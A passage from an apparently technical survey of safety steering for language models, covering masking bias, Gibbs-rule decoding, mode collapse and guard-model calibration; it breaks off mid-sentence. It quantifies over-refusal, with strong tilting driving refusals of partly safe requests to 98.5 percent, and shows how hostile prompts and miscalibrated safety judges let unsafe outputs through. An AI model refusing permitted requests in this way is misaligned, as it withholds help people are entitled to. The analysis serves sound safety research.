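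A simulation by Melcer and colleagues shows why grammars differ so much. Their model generates three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. Forbidding only AAA gave a divergence of 0.008, not far above the 0.001 measured with nothing forbidden. Forbidding every string that starts with A except AAC gave 0.38. Under masking, a third of all strings still start with A, and all of them become AAC, which should make up only a nineteenth of the output. Masking does most damage when a common opening has few valid endings. In safety steering, this is often true of an opening that complies with a dangerous request.

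Özgü and colleagues also tested a rough estimate of h. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether the base model would finish validly, given the current state of the grammar checker and the candidate token. Multiplying the masked probabilities by this estimate reduced the average divergence on the 14 grammars from 0.16 to 0.04, though it made results worse on two of the grammars and one of the SQL questions. The overall improvement supports the view that missing lookahead causes most of the bias.

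Masking also appears to reduce accuracy. In Dang and colleagues' test on SQL queries, masking alone gave the right database result 59.8 percent of the time. Writing eight drafts in parallel and reweighting them to offset the bias raised this to 67.2 percent. Reddy and colleagues found a larger gap on school mathematics problems whose answers had to be in JSON. A one-billion-parameter model solved 15.2 percent under masking, but 39.0 percent when it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the JSON with the draft in its prompt. Part of this gain probably comes from working through the problem before answering. Adding the draft to the prompt also changes the posterior, so the result does not measure how far masking was from the original target.

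Other recent methods build on the masked distribution. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. It distinguishes the "locally projected" target, which masking defines, from the true conditional distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) says the true conditional distribution is generally impractical to compute. It keeps the mask and trains the model on rewards for the texts that masked generation produces.

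### Judging unfinished text as if it were finished

A program can check whether half a JSON object could still become valid, but no such check exists for safety. A safety judge can rate the unfinished text, and its rating can be used in place of h, but these judges are usually trained on complete answers. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that some steering methods use an external safety score in place of h. ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) can also work with an ordinary reward model. It adds a weighted score to each candidate token's probability and always picks the token with the highest total, so it doesn't sample from a distribution.

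A rating of the text so far can be higher or lower than h. Suppose someone asks about mixing household cleaners, and the base model is equally likely to open with "Sure, here is how" or "Bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas". The first opening contains nothing harmful, so the judge rates it 0.95, although only 30 percent of its continuations are safe. The second mentions a toxic gas, so the judge rates it 0.4, although 90 percent of its continuations are safe because most of them are warnings.

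With the correct weights of 0.3 and 0.9, the sampler would choose the first opening 25 percent of the time. With the judge's ratings, it does so 70 percent of the time. If the base model then finishes the text unaided, 48 percent of the answers are safe, compared with 60 percent without steering and 75 percent with the correct weights.

This mistake resembles the plug-in estimate in image steering, where the judge rates a blurred average that is not a possible finished picture. Masking is a special case of the same mistake because, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out, it applies the yes-or-no test for finished texts to each prefix. A prefix without the letter "e" passes that test, however unlikely the model is to finish the sentence without one. Training the judge on prefixes labeled with how each text turned out would remove the mismatch, because the judge would then estimate h.

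### The token-level Gibbs rule

Some methods do use an estimate of the chance that a text will end safely, but put it into a different formula. Let V be the probability that the base model, continuing unsteered, will finish safely. For a yes-or-no judge, V is the same as h under hard conditioning. Einbinder and colleagues describe several methods that use the token-level Gibbs rule:

q(token | prefix) is proportional to p(token | prefix) · exp(λ · V(prefix + token))

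The factor λ sets the strength of the steering. At each step, the Gibbs rule maximises the average V of the next token minus 1/λ times the KL divergence of the next-token distribution from the base model's. It resembles the exponential tilt, which solves a similar problem once for whole texts rather than separately for each token.

The tilt gives each finished text with reward r a weight of exp(λ · r). The results differ because the exact rule averages exp(λ · r) over the texts that could follow a token, while the Gibbs rule averages the reward first and then takes the exponential. If r is 1 for safe texts and 0 for unsafe ones, the exact weight is 1 + V · (exp(λ) − 1) and the Gibbs weight is exp(λ · V). The two weights agree when V is 0 or 1, but in between the Gibbs weight is too low. Multiplying an image model's guidance by a constant similarly undervalues outputs whose final rating is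 still uncertain.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to open with "Sure" or "Sorry". Half of the texts that start with "Sure" end safely, and all texts that start with "Sorry" do. With λ = 2, the mixtures are as follows.

| Kind of text | Base model | Exponential tilt | Gibbs rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", safe | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| "Sure", unsafe | 25% | 4% | 3% |
| "Sorry" | 50% | 64% | 73% |

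The Gibbs rule produces more refusals and fewer safe, helpful answers than the tilt. V is calculated for "Sure" as if the unsteered model will write the rest of the text, but the sampler will keep steering, which removes most of the remaining risk. The rule counts that risk in full, so it avoids an opening that later steps could have made safe.

The error can also make harmful text more likely. With λ = 5, a token that leads to safe text one time in ten should get about 16 times as much weight as a token that never does, but the Gibbs rule gives it only 1.6 times as much. When every available token is risky, the rule therefore does little to steer away from those that never lead to safe text, whereas hard conditioning would exclude them.

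But the Gibbs rule has its own guarantee. Einbinder and colleagues consider a version that sets λ anew at each step, just high enough for the average V of the next token to reach a chosen level c. If the base model already reaches c, λ is zero and the probabilities don't change. They prove that with this version, the share of safe texts is at least c. This may be enough for a developer who only needs a minimum level of safety, but the proof requires exact values of V.

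The exponential magnifies errors in the estimated values. Einbinder and colleagues show that errors of at most η in V can shift the next-token distribution by up to tanh(λη/2) in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. For λ = 5 and η = 0.05, the shift can reach 0.12 at a single step. This sensitivity is one reason they propose value-filtered decoding, which bans low-value tokens and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

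### How small errors grow with length

A text of 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 steering decisions, so a small error in the estimate of h can have a large effect on finished texts, even with the exact rule. In Example 3.1 of Rohatgi and colleagues, a base model writes the tokens a, b and c with equal probability, and a condition forbids c. Under the posterior, every token is a or b with equal probability. An estimate of h might be exact except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is a.

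With ε = 0.05, the sampler writes a with probability 1.05/2.05, or 51.2 percent, instead of 50. Nobody would notice this in a short text, but it adds up:

| Length in tokens | Total variation distance from the posterior |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 |

At 10,000 tokens, counting the a's in a single text is enough to tell with 89 percent accuracy whether it came from this sampler or from the posterior. Every text would still pass a safety test, because none contains the forbidden token. The harm would be slight if a and b stood for two acceptable ways of phrasing a sentence, but long answers would drift towards one tone if they stood for a more and a less cautious one.

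Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that some errors in h do not build up in this way. Write ĥ for the estimate and N(s) for the average of ĥ over the tokens that the base model might add to the prefix s. At each step, the sampler has to divide by N(s) to make its probabilities sum to one. Multiplying all the steps together gives the probability of a finished text:

q(text) = p(text) · ĥ(text) / N(start) · (the product of ĥ(s) / N(s) over all the prefixes s in between)

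The true h always equals the average of its own values one token later, so every factor in the last product is 1. An estimate with the same property is called self-consistent. A self-consistent estimate may still be wrong, but it is the exact h for some slightly different judge, and the sampler draws exactly from that judge's posterior. If the estimate is within 5 percent of the true h for every finished text, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the intended posterior is at most 0.024, whatever the length of the text.

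The estimate in Example 3.1 is not self-consistent. It is 5 percent too high after an a and correct after a b, but in both cases its average one token later is 2.5 percent too high. The factor ĥ(s)/N(s) is therefore about 1.024 after every a and 0.976 after every b, and nothing later in the text cancels the difference. A text with 530 a's is thus 4.3 times as likely as a text of the same length with 500, although they are equally likely under the posterior. Masking has the same defect because it sets ĥ to 1 for every valid prefix, while N(s) is the probability α of the allowed tokens.

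Nothing ensures that a network that predicts h separately for each prefix will be self-consistent. One can enforce self-consistency by training a second language model and computing ĥ from the ratio of its token probabilities to those of the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which values computed this way seemed to steer better than directly predicted ones, but note that they may be harder to learn.

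In their Example 3.2, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the exponential tilt favours 1 enough to raise its share to 73 percent. The estimate for each prefix is the true h of that prefix without its last token, so it is correct but one token late. It is never wrong by more than a factor of 2. But it gives both candidates for the next token the same value, so the reward has no effect and the sampler writes 1 only half of the time. The KL divergence from the sampler's output to the target is 0.12 per token, or 12 for a text of 100 tokens. A safety network that detected a harmful turn only one token after it began would fail in the same way.

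Learned estimates show signs of this delay. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write strings of nested brackets and gave it unusual openings, which it seldom completed correctly. On one such opening, the unsteered model succeeded 2.8 percent of the time, and steering each token with a learned estimate of h raised this to 58 percent. In a run where about half of the completions failed, the first mistake most often came at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens. The average estimate fell quickly over the following tokens, too late for a sampler that cannot delete what it has written. Their own sampler, VGB, can remove tokens, so it can still respond when the estimate falls late.

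## Why steered models lose variety

A steered model often gives fewer kinds of answer than its base model. This is known as mode collapse, and it has three possible causes. The target distribution may give almost all its probability to one kind of answer. A model trained to match the target may learn only part of it. Or a biased sampler may miss answers that the target contains, as DPS did when it put 99 percent of its output in one of two equally likely groups. The cause matters because a better sampler can't restore variety that the target lacks.

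### When the target itself is concentrated

Dividing the tilt's probability for one output by its probability for another cancels the normalising constant:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [p(x₁) / p(x₂)] · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / beta)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to work out when the target is varied. If two outputs are equally common in the prior, the ratio of their probabilities in the target grows exponentially with the difference between their rewards. At beta = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output about 10^43 times as probable as the other. If the rewards are equal, the target keeps the prior's ratio at every beta, so an answer that the base model gives 15 times as often as an equally good one stays 15 times as common.

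When two outputs differ in both reward and prior probability, beta determines which is more probable. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, an output with reward 0.75 was 6.7 times as probable under the prior as one with reward 1.0. The formula makes the two equally likely at beta = 0.13, and in the trained model the more probable output did switch between beta = 0.15 and beta = 0.10. They conclude that collapse can be the correct optimum, which training would reach even with unlimited computation and perfect optimisation.

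Over-refusal can arise in the same way. In the earlier example, a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal have safety likelihoods of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising these to a power gamma, equivalent to setting beta to 1/gamma, increases refusals' share of the target, and therefore a perfect sampler's refusal rate, from 15 percent at gamma = 1 to 49 percent at gamma = 10 and 98.5 percent at gamma = 50. Refusals become more likely than partial answers at a gamma of about 10.4.

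The refusal rate is high because the small difference between 0.9 and 1.0 becomes a factor of 194 when their ratio is raised to the fiftieth power. A yes-or-no judge that accepted both partial answers and refusals would leave them in their prior ratio of three to one however small beta became, so greater strictness would not reduce the variety of accepted answers.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing the share of valid outputs directly, because the same beta has different effects on different base models. To make 90 percent of outputs valid, beta has to be 0.23 if 10 percent of the base model's outputs are valid, and 0.45 if half are.

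### Why a KL penalty does not guarantee variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, claim that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to detect them. The first model's errors need to vary, because a detector trained on only one kind would learn to catch only that kind. Their proof uses the formula for the tilt. If the prior gives every output a positive probability, multiplying that probability by an exponential keeps it positive, so the optimum excludes no output.

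This is true, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At gamma = 50, the full answer in the three-answer example has a probability of about 5 in 10^15. A service that answered this question a billion times a day would give the full answer about once every 500 years. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty's strength approaches zero. Their theorem rules out a probability of exactly zero, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all the good answers have a substantial probability.

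Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a corresponding limit for groups of answers that use the same strategy. As the gap between the best and second-best rewards grows relative to beta, the optimum's probability of using the best strategy approaches 1. The result also holds for a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. In the three-answer example, the reward gap between a refusal and a partial answer is only 0.105, but at beta = 1/50 that is more than five times beta, which is enough to produce 98.5 percent refusals.

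### Giving every good answer the same weight

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It changes the rewards of all outputs at or above a chosen threshold. Among these good outputs, the method picks the one that is most common in the prior as an anchor, z, and gives each good output x the new reward

r(z) + beta · log(p(z) / p(x))

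Multiplying p(x) by the exponential of this reward divided by beta gives p(z) · exp(r(z) / beta), which does not depend on x. This makes all good outputs equally likely under the new target, while outputs below the threshold keep their old rewards. In training, the method picks the anchor from each batch of sampled answers, so it needs only a few extra lines of code.

The table shows MARA applied to the three-answer example, with a likelihood threshold of 0.9 and each kind of answer treated as a single output.

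| Target | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamma = 1 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| gamma = 10 | 0.3% | 51% | 49% |
| gamma = 50 | almost 0 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| gamma = 50 with MARA | almost 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard conditioning on a likelihood of at least 0.9 | 0 | 75% | 25% |

MARA restores the partial answer, but it still produces twice as many refusals as hard conditioning because it discards the base model's relative probabilities for good answers. Those probabilities offer some protection in safety steering. Under exact sampling, a harmful text that the judge wrongly accepts can be at most 1/Z times as likely as it was under the base model. MARA removes that limit, and its target makes such a text as likely as the most typical good answer, even if the base model almost never produces it.

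GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, which they asked to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

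The gains on open-ended chat were smaller. The better of two versions of MARA scored 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 to 4.62, but a measure of variety in meaning stayed at 0.193, below the base model's 0.220. In drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules (6,834 instead of 6,569 in one task), but their structures were no more varied.

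### When a model learns only part of the target

The experiment with 1 and 2 doesn't fit the theory of a concentrated target very well. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them. A run that collapsed to the less common number moved away from its target, and so did any run that stopped producing a number the base model produced reasonably often. Training must have caused some of the loss of variety.

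Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, so, as *FlowCPO* (2026) points out, parts of the target that the model rarely samples contribute little to training. Forward KL has the same optimum if the model can represent the target exactly. Otherwise, reverse KL tends to select a part of the target that the model can match well, while forward KL spreads the model over the whole target and some outputs outside it.

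Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is valid if its first and last digits are equal, as they are in about 35 percent of the base model's output. In the trained model, the last digit depends only on the middle one, so the model can't match it directly to the first. It can still produce valid strings reliably by repeating one digit throughout. At beta = 1/5, reverse KL training puts 97 percent of the output on 000, 111 and 222. At beta = 1/10, the string 000 alone gets 97 percent, although the hard-conditioned target gives about half its probability to the six valid strings that mix digits.

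The best forward KL fit keeps far more of the target's variety, but only 39 percent of its strings are valid. If valid strings represented safe answers, this model would be hardly safer than the unsteered one. The choice of divergence can therefore determine whether an imperfect model loses safe answers or keeps unsafe ones.

Large language models are far more flexible than this one, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual intuitions about the two divergences don't carry over to them. But Dymetman cites proofs that even a simple yes-or-no test can define a target that no standard language model can match. He also found that a model able to represent the target exactly still collapsed when beta was small. The early push towards valid strings drove it close to a single output before it could spread out. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate beta greatly reduced the collapse.

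Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for that early push. They consider a model with one adjustable number for each possible answer. When training raises the expected reward without a KL penalty, log(p_i / p_j) changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a_i is the amount by which answer i's reward exceeds the current average. Each answer's push is multiplied by its own probability, so the more common of two equally good answers grows faster.

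For example, a model might give two equally safe kinds of answer 30 and 20 percent of the time and unsafe answers the other 50 percent. Solving the equation numerically shows that when training has cut unsafe answers to 1 percent, the split between the safe ones has gone from 60/40 to about 83/17. Hard conditioning would have kept it at 60/40. When the safe answers earn equal rewards, progress towards the complete collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable slows greatly as unsafe answers disappear, because the average reward approaches the reward for safe answers. A KL penalty, which their equation leaves out, would also pull the split back towards the prior's ratio.

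Their remedy divides each answer's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage that common answers have. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO and a method called FlowRL both concentrated on one region, while the corrected method recovered all four. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outcomes. But the corrected method is meant to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward, regardless of the prior. If the safety likelihoods were used as rewards in the three-answer example, refusals would make up 42 percent of answers, compared with 15 percent under the posterior.

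### Distribution matching in practice

Other recent methods keep the target and change how they fit the model to it. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) start from hard conditioning on correct answers and use a family of divergences to fit the model. A setting called alpha moves the divergence between forward KL and reverse KL. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 attempts did.

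Settings close to reverse KL matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. With alpha at 0.25, closer to forward KL, the model solved the most problems within 256 attempts, though it was less reliable on any single attempt. A model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty solved more problems than the base model on the first attempt, but fewer within 16 attempts. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

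Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of variety. This seems to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues because the two groups define variety differently. GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be about equally likely, so they consider a target that preserves a lopsided prior already collapsed. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the prior's proportions among correct answers, which is also the aim of safety steering by posterior inference. With graded rewards and a small beta, however, the target loses variety under either definition.

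The Lean experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the divergence either. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, and adding a strong one to GRPO preserved much of the base model's ability to solve hard problems. Kruszewski and colleagues also leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best model training could reach or because it changes the path training takes.

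Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a matching term to GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the term pushes its relative preferences among them towards a distribution tilted by reward. They meant to approximate forward KL but used a squared error because it was more stable. On hard optimisation puzzles, such as finding short routes, average solution quality rose from 40.1 to 43.9 percent of a reference solution's. This is only indirect evidence of greater variety, and their model's output was less random than GRPO's. The method also can't restore a kind of answer that never appears in the sampled group.

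For diffusion models, *TMPO* (2026) uses forward KL to match a set of sampled generation paths to a tilted target. It proves that no path's probability can fall short of the target by more than the square root of half the divergence. At a divergence of 0.02, this bound allows a shortfall of 10 percentage points, so it does not guarantee that a path with a target probability of 5 percent keeps any probability.

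### When lost variety is a safety problem

For a plainly dangerous request, the developer usually wants answers concentrated on a refusal, because variety helps an attacker who can ask repeatedly. If the three-answer example described such a request, 26 percent of answers at gamma = 1 would be unsafe, and ten independent attempts would produce at least one unsafe answer 95 percent of the time. At gamma = 50, the figure would be about 1.5 percent. Concentration is also harmless when a question has one right answer, such as what number to call in an emergency.

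The same refusal rate is a problem when the question is ambiguous. Someone planning a firework display would almost never get the partial answer, even though the judge rates it safe nine times in ten. Variety also helps when a second system chooses among several drafts, because 16 copies of one draft give it nothing to choose from.

Collapse can also spread a judge's mistake. Suppose the judge accepts ten equally common kinds of medical advice and overlooks a dangerous error in one of them. The posterior under hard conditioning gives the faulty advice to one user in ten. A collapsed model gives it to nobody or to everybody. If the error slightly raises the score, a strongly tilted target will favour the faulty advice. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that each output of a collapsed model can score well, and that the problem appears only in measures of the whole distribution, such as diversity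 or coverage of different tasks.

Methods that preserve variety also have a safety drawback. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that theirs follows the verifier less strictly, which matters little for proofs but could be more worrying when training a model to follow a policy. They mention the option of keeping a verifier running while the model is in use. In Dymetman's example, filtering the forward KL model this way would take between two and three drafts for each valid string and would keep much more variety than the collapsed model has.

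## Safety scores that are not calibrated probabilities

Developers mostly compare safety classifiers by how well they separate safe outputs from unsafe ones. But Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the scores, so the size of each score matters as well as its rank.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks outputs, is the probability that a randomly chosen safe output scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC the same, but it can affect calibration, which depends on the scores' values. If a classifier is calibrated, 90 percent of the outputs it rates 0.9 are safe, for example. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

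Suppose that 10 percent of a model's drafts are unsafe. A review passes 98 percent of the safe drafts and 5 percent of the unsafe ones, and the developer conditions on passing. With these likelihoods, the unsafe share of the posterior is 0.1 · 0.05 / (0.1 · 0.05 + 0.9 · 0.98), or 0.56 percent. If the classifier meant to predict the review instead returns the cube roots of these probabilities, 0.993 and 0.368, it ranks the drafts in the same order as the true probabilities do. But using its scores as likelihoods makes the unsafe share seven times as high.

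| Unsafe drafts in the prior | Likelihood if safe | Likelihood if unsafe | Unsafe share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.56% |
| 10% | 0.993 | 0.368 | 4.0% |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.05 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.993 | 0.368 | 77% |

The result also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of drafts that are unsafe before steering. A hostile prompt that raises it from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the odds of an unsafe draft by 81. With the original likelihoods, the posterior probability of an unsafe draft is then 31 percent. To bring it back to 0.56 percent, the review would have to pass only about one unsafe draft in 1,600 instead of one in 20.

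Conditioning requires only the right ratios between scores. A classifier that halved every likelihood would be badly calibrated, but the factor of one half cancels when the posterior is rescaled. So Na and colleagues assume a score proportional to the probability of safety when they guide images directly. The factor can even differ between prompts, because each prompt has its own normalising constant. Good ranking doesn't ensure the right ratios, since taking the cube root of every score preserves the ranking but changes the ratios.

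### How far a wrong score can move the posterior

*Inverse problems: a Bayesian perspective* (Stuart, 2010) gives conditions under which a small error in the log-likelihood causes only a small error in the posterior. In the simplest case, the log-likelihood is wrong by at most e everywhere, so each likelihood is wrong by a factor of at most exp(e). The normalising constant is an average of likelihoods, so it is wrong by at most the same factor. The posterior density is the likelihood times the prior, divided by this constant, so it changes by a factor of at most exp(2e).

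Einbinder and colleagues prove a bound for single tokens that also holds for whole outputs, so the same error moves the posterior by at most tanh(e/2) in total variation distance.

With the exponential tilt, the log-likelihood is the reward divided by beta, so a small beta magnifies any error in the reward. The table shows the two bounds for a reward that is wrong by at most 0.1.

| beta | e | Largest factor by which a density changes | Largest total variation distance |
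|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 55 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 500 million | 0.9999 |

These are worst cases, but strong steering favors outputs that the reward model overrates, so the errors are not random. Björn Sprungk's *On the local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian inverse problems* (2020) replaces the limit on the largest error with one on the average error under the prior. It also finds that the posterior becomes more sensitive as it concentrates.

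For a likelihood between 0 and 1, the total variation distance between the approximate and exact posteriors is at most the average absolute error in the likelihood divided by Z. An average error of 0.05 therefore moves the posterior by at most 0.06 when Z is 0.9, but the bound rises to 0.5 when Z is 0.1. Z tends to be small for hostile prompts, so the same classifier can distort the posterior much more on those prompts.

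A judge with a small average error can also greatly change how often one kind of output appears. In the household-cleaner example, a faulty judge rated instructions for making a toxic gas 0.5 instead of 0.02. The ratio is 25, so exp(2e) is 625. The instructions' share of the posterior actually rose about 23-fold, from 0.28 percent to 6.5 percent. The judge's ECE on the prior's answers is still only 0.048, because these instructions make up a tenth of those answers.

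### Tempering a likelihood that may be wrong

Statisticians who distrust a likelihood sometimes temper it, which means raising it to a power w between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Tempering is a form of generalised Bayesian inference. If a likelihood is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions about the data are false, the ordinary posterior may be far too confident. For example, the likelihood might treat related observations as independent. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) studied a regression problem in which the ordinary posterior kept favouring needlessly complicated models, and found that an exponent below 1 fixed this.

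In safety steering, a developer might similarly multiply the ratings of three classifiers in the belief that they are independent. If all three learned from the same labels and make the same mistakes, the product includes the same evidence three times. Raising the product to the power 1/3 corrects this. More generally, tempering raises the likelihood to a power w below 1, which reduces an error of up to e in the log-likelihood to at most w · e. The largest factor by which the error can change a density then falls from exp(2e) to exp(2we).

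But tempering weakens correct evidence just as much. Taking cube roots in the first example tempered a sound likelihood with w = 1/3, which raised the unsafe share from 0.56 to 4.0 percent. Tempering moves the posterior towards the prior. This is reasonable if the prior is trustworthy, but safety steering is used because the prior produces unsafe outputs.

A single exponent also can't correct the order of the scores. The faulty judge rated both the gas instructions and the list of dangerous combinations 0.5, so their scores stay equal at every w. And tempering can't give any probability to an output whose likelihood is zero.

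Temperature scaling uses labelled examples to make a more informed correction. It divides a classifier's log-odds by one constant, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. It also keeps the order of the scores. How well it works depends on whether one constant suits all the classifier's errors.

### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of them, including its own LLaDA-Guard, on seven held-out datasets. The ranking score in the selection below is the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over six datasets. It reaches 100 if every unsafe item scores as more dangerous than every safe one.

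| Guard model | Ranking | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 0.138 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 0.109 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 0.088 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 0.095 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4 | 0.258 | 0.03 to 0.65 |

Qwen3Guard ranks best of all 13 but is less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3, which ranks much worse. Calibration also varies greatly with the source of the text. Granite Guardian's highest error is on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

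ECE doesn't measure how extreme a classifier's mistakes are. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same average ECE (0.126 and 0.127), but their log losses are 0.50 and 1.69. Log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so Llama Guard 4 evidently gives some correct labels a probability close to zero. Such errors can greatly distort a posterior.

These averages pool items from many prompts, so they may include errors that would cancel within a prompt. Another test by Lek and colleagues is closer to what steering requires. They paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and had each guard classify the response. Over 250 responses, switching to the unsafe prompt raised the probability of "unsafe" by an average of 0.39 for Qwen3Guard, 0.10 for LLaDA-Guard, and 0.01 for ShieldGemma, which has a separate template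 for judging responses.

Calibration errors in safety scores can distort steering on hostile prompts. Suppose that 90 percent of drafts comply with a dangerous request and have a correct score of 0.05, while the rest refuse and have a correct score of 0.95. Weighting the drafts by these scores gives a posterior in which 32 percent of answers are unsafe. If the hostile prompt lowers the score for refusals to 0.56 and leaves the score for compliant drafts unchanged, the unsafe share rises to 45 percent.

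*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models' safety scores vary between paraphrases, and that smaller models are less consistent. A posterior based on such scores would favour some phrasings over others with the same meaning.

When questions are asked in languages other than English, models' accuracy falls more than their confidence. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that assign a probability to each possible answer, including on questions about whether a text is harmful. On the same items in 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence only 1.8 points lower. The mismatch was worst for safety questions in Swahili, where overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. A confidence threshold that gave 95 percent accuracy in English gave 90 percent in Tamil.

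These figures may understate the problem, because language models had translated about a fifth of the non-English items. When Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same questions, the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. Temperature scaling with 500 labelled items per language lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1 to 2.9 percent, but no single temperature helped for two of the models.

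A change of topic or dataset has similar effects. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guard's decision was correct and tested them on 13 held-out datasets, where the best average ECE was 0.206. Lek and colleagues report that *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found guards overconfident on responses from unfamiliar models and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Steering may itself cause such a shift, because it changes the kind of text the classifier judges.

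Safety scores can be better calibrated on familiar data. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of an unsafe answer and learns from labelled samples of a model's possible continuations. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.007 and 0.028 for three language models, but training and testing both used the PKU safety dataset, and an automated judge supplied the labels.

If only the base rate changes, and safe and unsafe texts each look the same as before, Bayes' rule can correct a classifier's probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) considers a classifier trained on social media posts of which 20 percent were unsafe. If that share rises to 35 percent, the correction is to multiply the odds of "unsafe" by (0.35/0.65) / (0.20/0.80), or 2.15. This raises a 50 percent probability of "unsafe" to 68 percent.

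The correction is much larger when a classifier calibrated on ordinary prompts is used on hostile ones. If the unsafe share of drafts rises from 10 to 90 percent, a draft scored at a 0.98 probability of being safe has a corrected probability of only 0.38. The correction requires estimating the base rate for each prompt, which the developer could do by classifying a sample of unsteered drafts.

### Using a threshold instead of a tilt

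Einbinder and colleagues reduce the need for calibrated probabilities by using the safety estimate only to decide which tokens to ban. Their value-filtered decoding bans every token for which V, the base model's chance of finishing safely, is below a threshold c:

q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) / Z_c if V(prefix + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here Z_c is the total probability of the permitted tokens. This distribution has a smaller KL divergence from the base model's than any other next-token distribution that avoids the banned tokens. Replacing V and c with their cube roots changes nothing, so a good ranking is enough once the threshold is set correctly.

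If V is exact and at least one token always passes, filtering never lowers the share of safe responses to any prompt, and that share is at least c. But filtering does not give the posterior. In the Gibbs rule example, the openings "Sure" and "Sorry" are equally common and have V of 0.5 and 1. Under hard conditioning, a third of the answers start with "Sure". Under filtering, half do if c is 0.4, and none do if c is 0.6.

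Under the threshold rule, errors in V change the next-token distribution only if they push a token across the threshold. Suppose the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.8, and the tokens close enough to cross the threshold have a total probability of 0.1 on each side. The distribution can then shift by up to 0.125 in total variation distance. Under the token-level Gibbs rule, which weights each token by an exponential of V, errors in any token's value affect the distribution.

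The method also limits needless interventions, meaning cases where the filter would have rejected a token in a response that turns out safe. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a prompt safely. For that prompt, the share of safe responses in which V ever falls below c is at most

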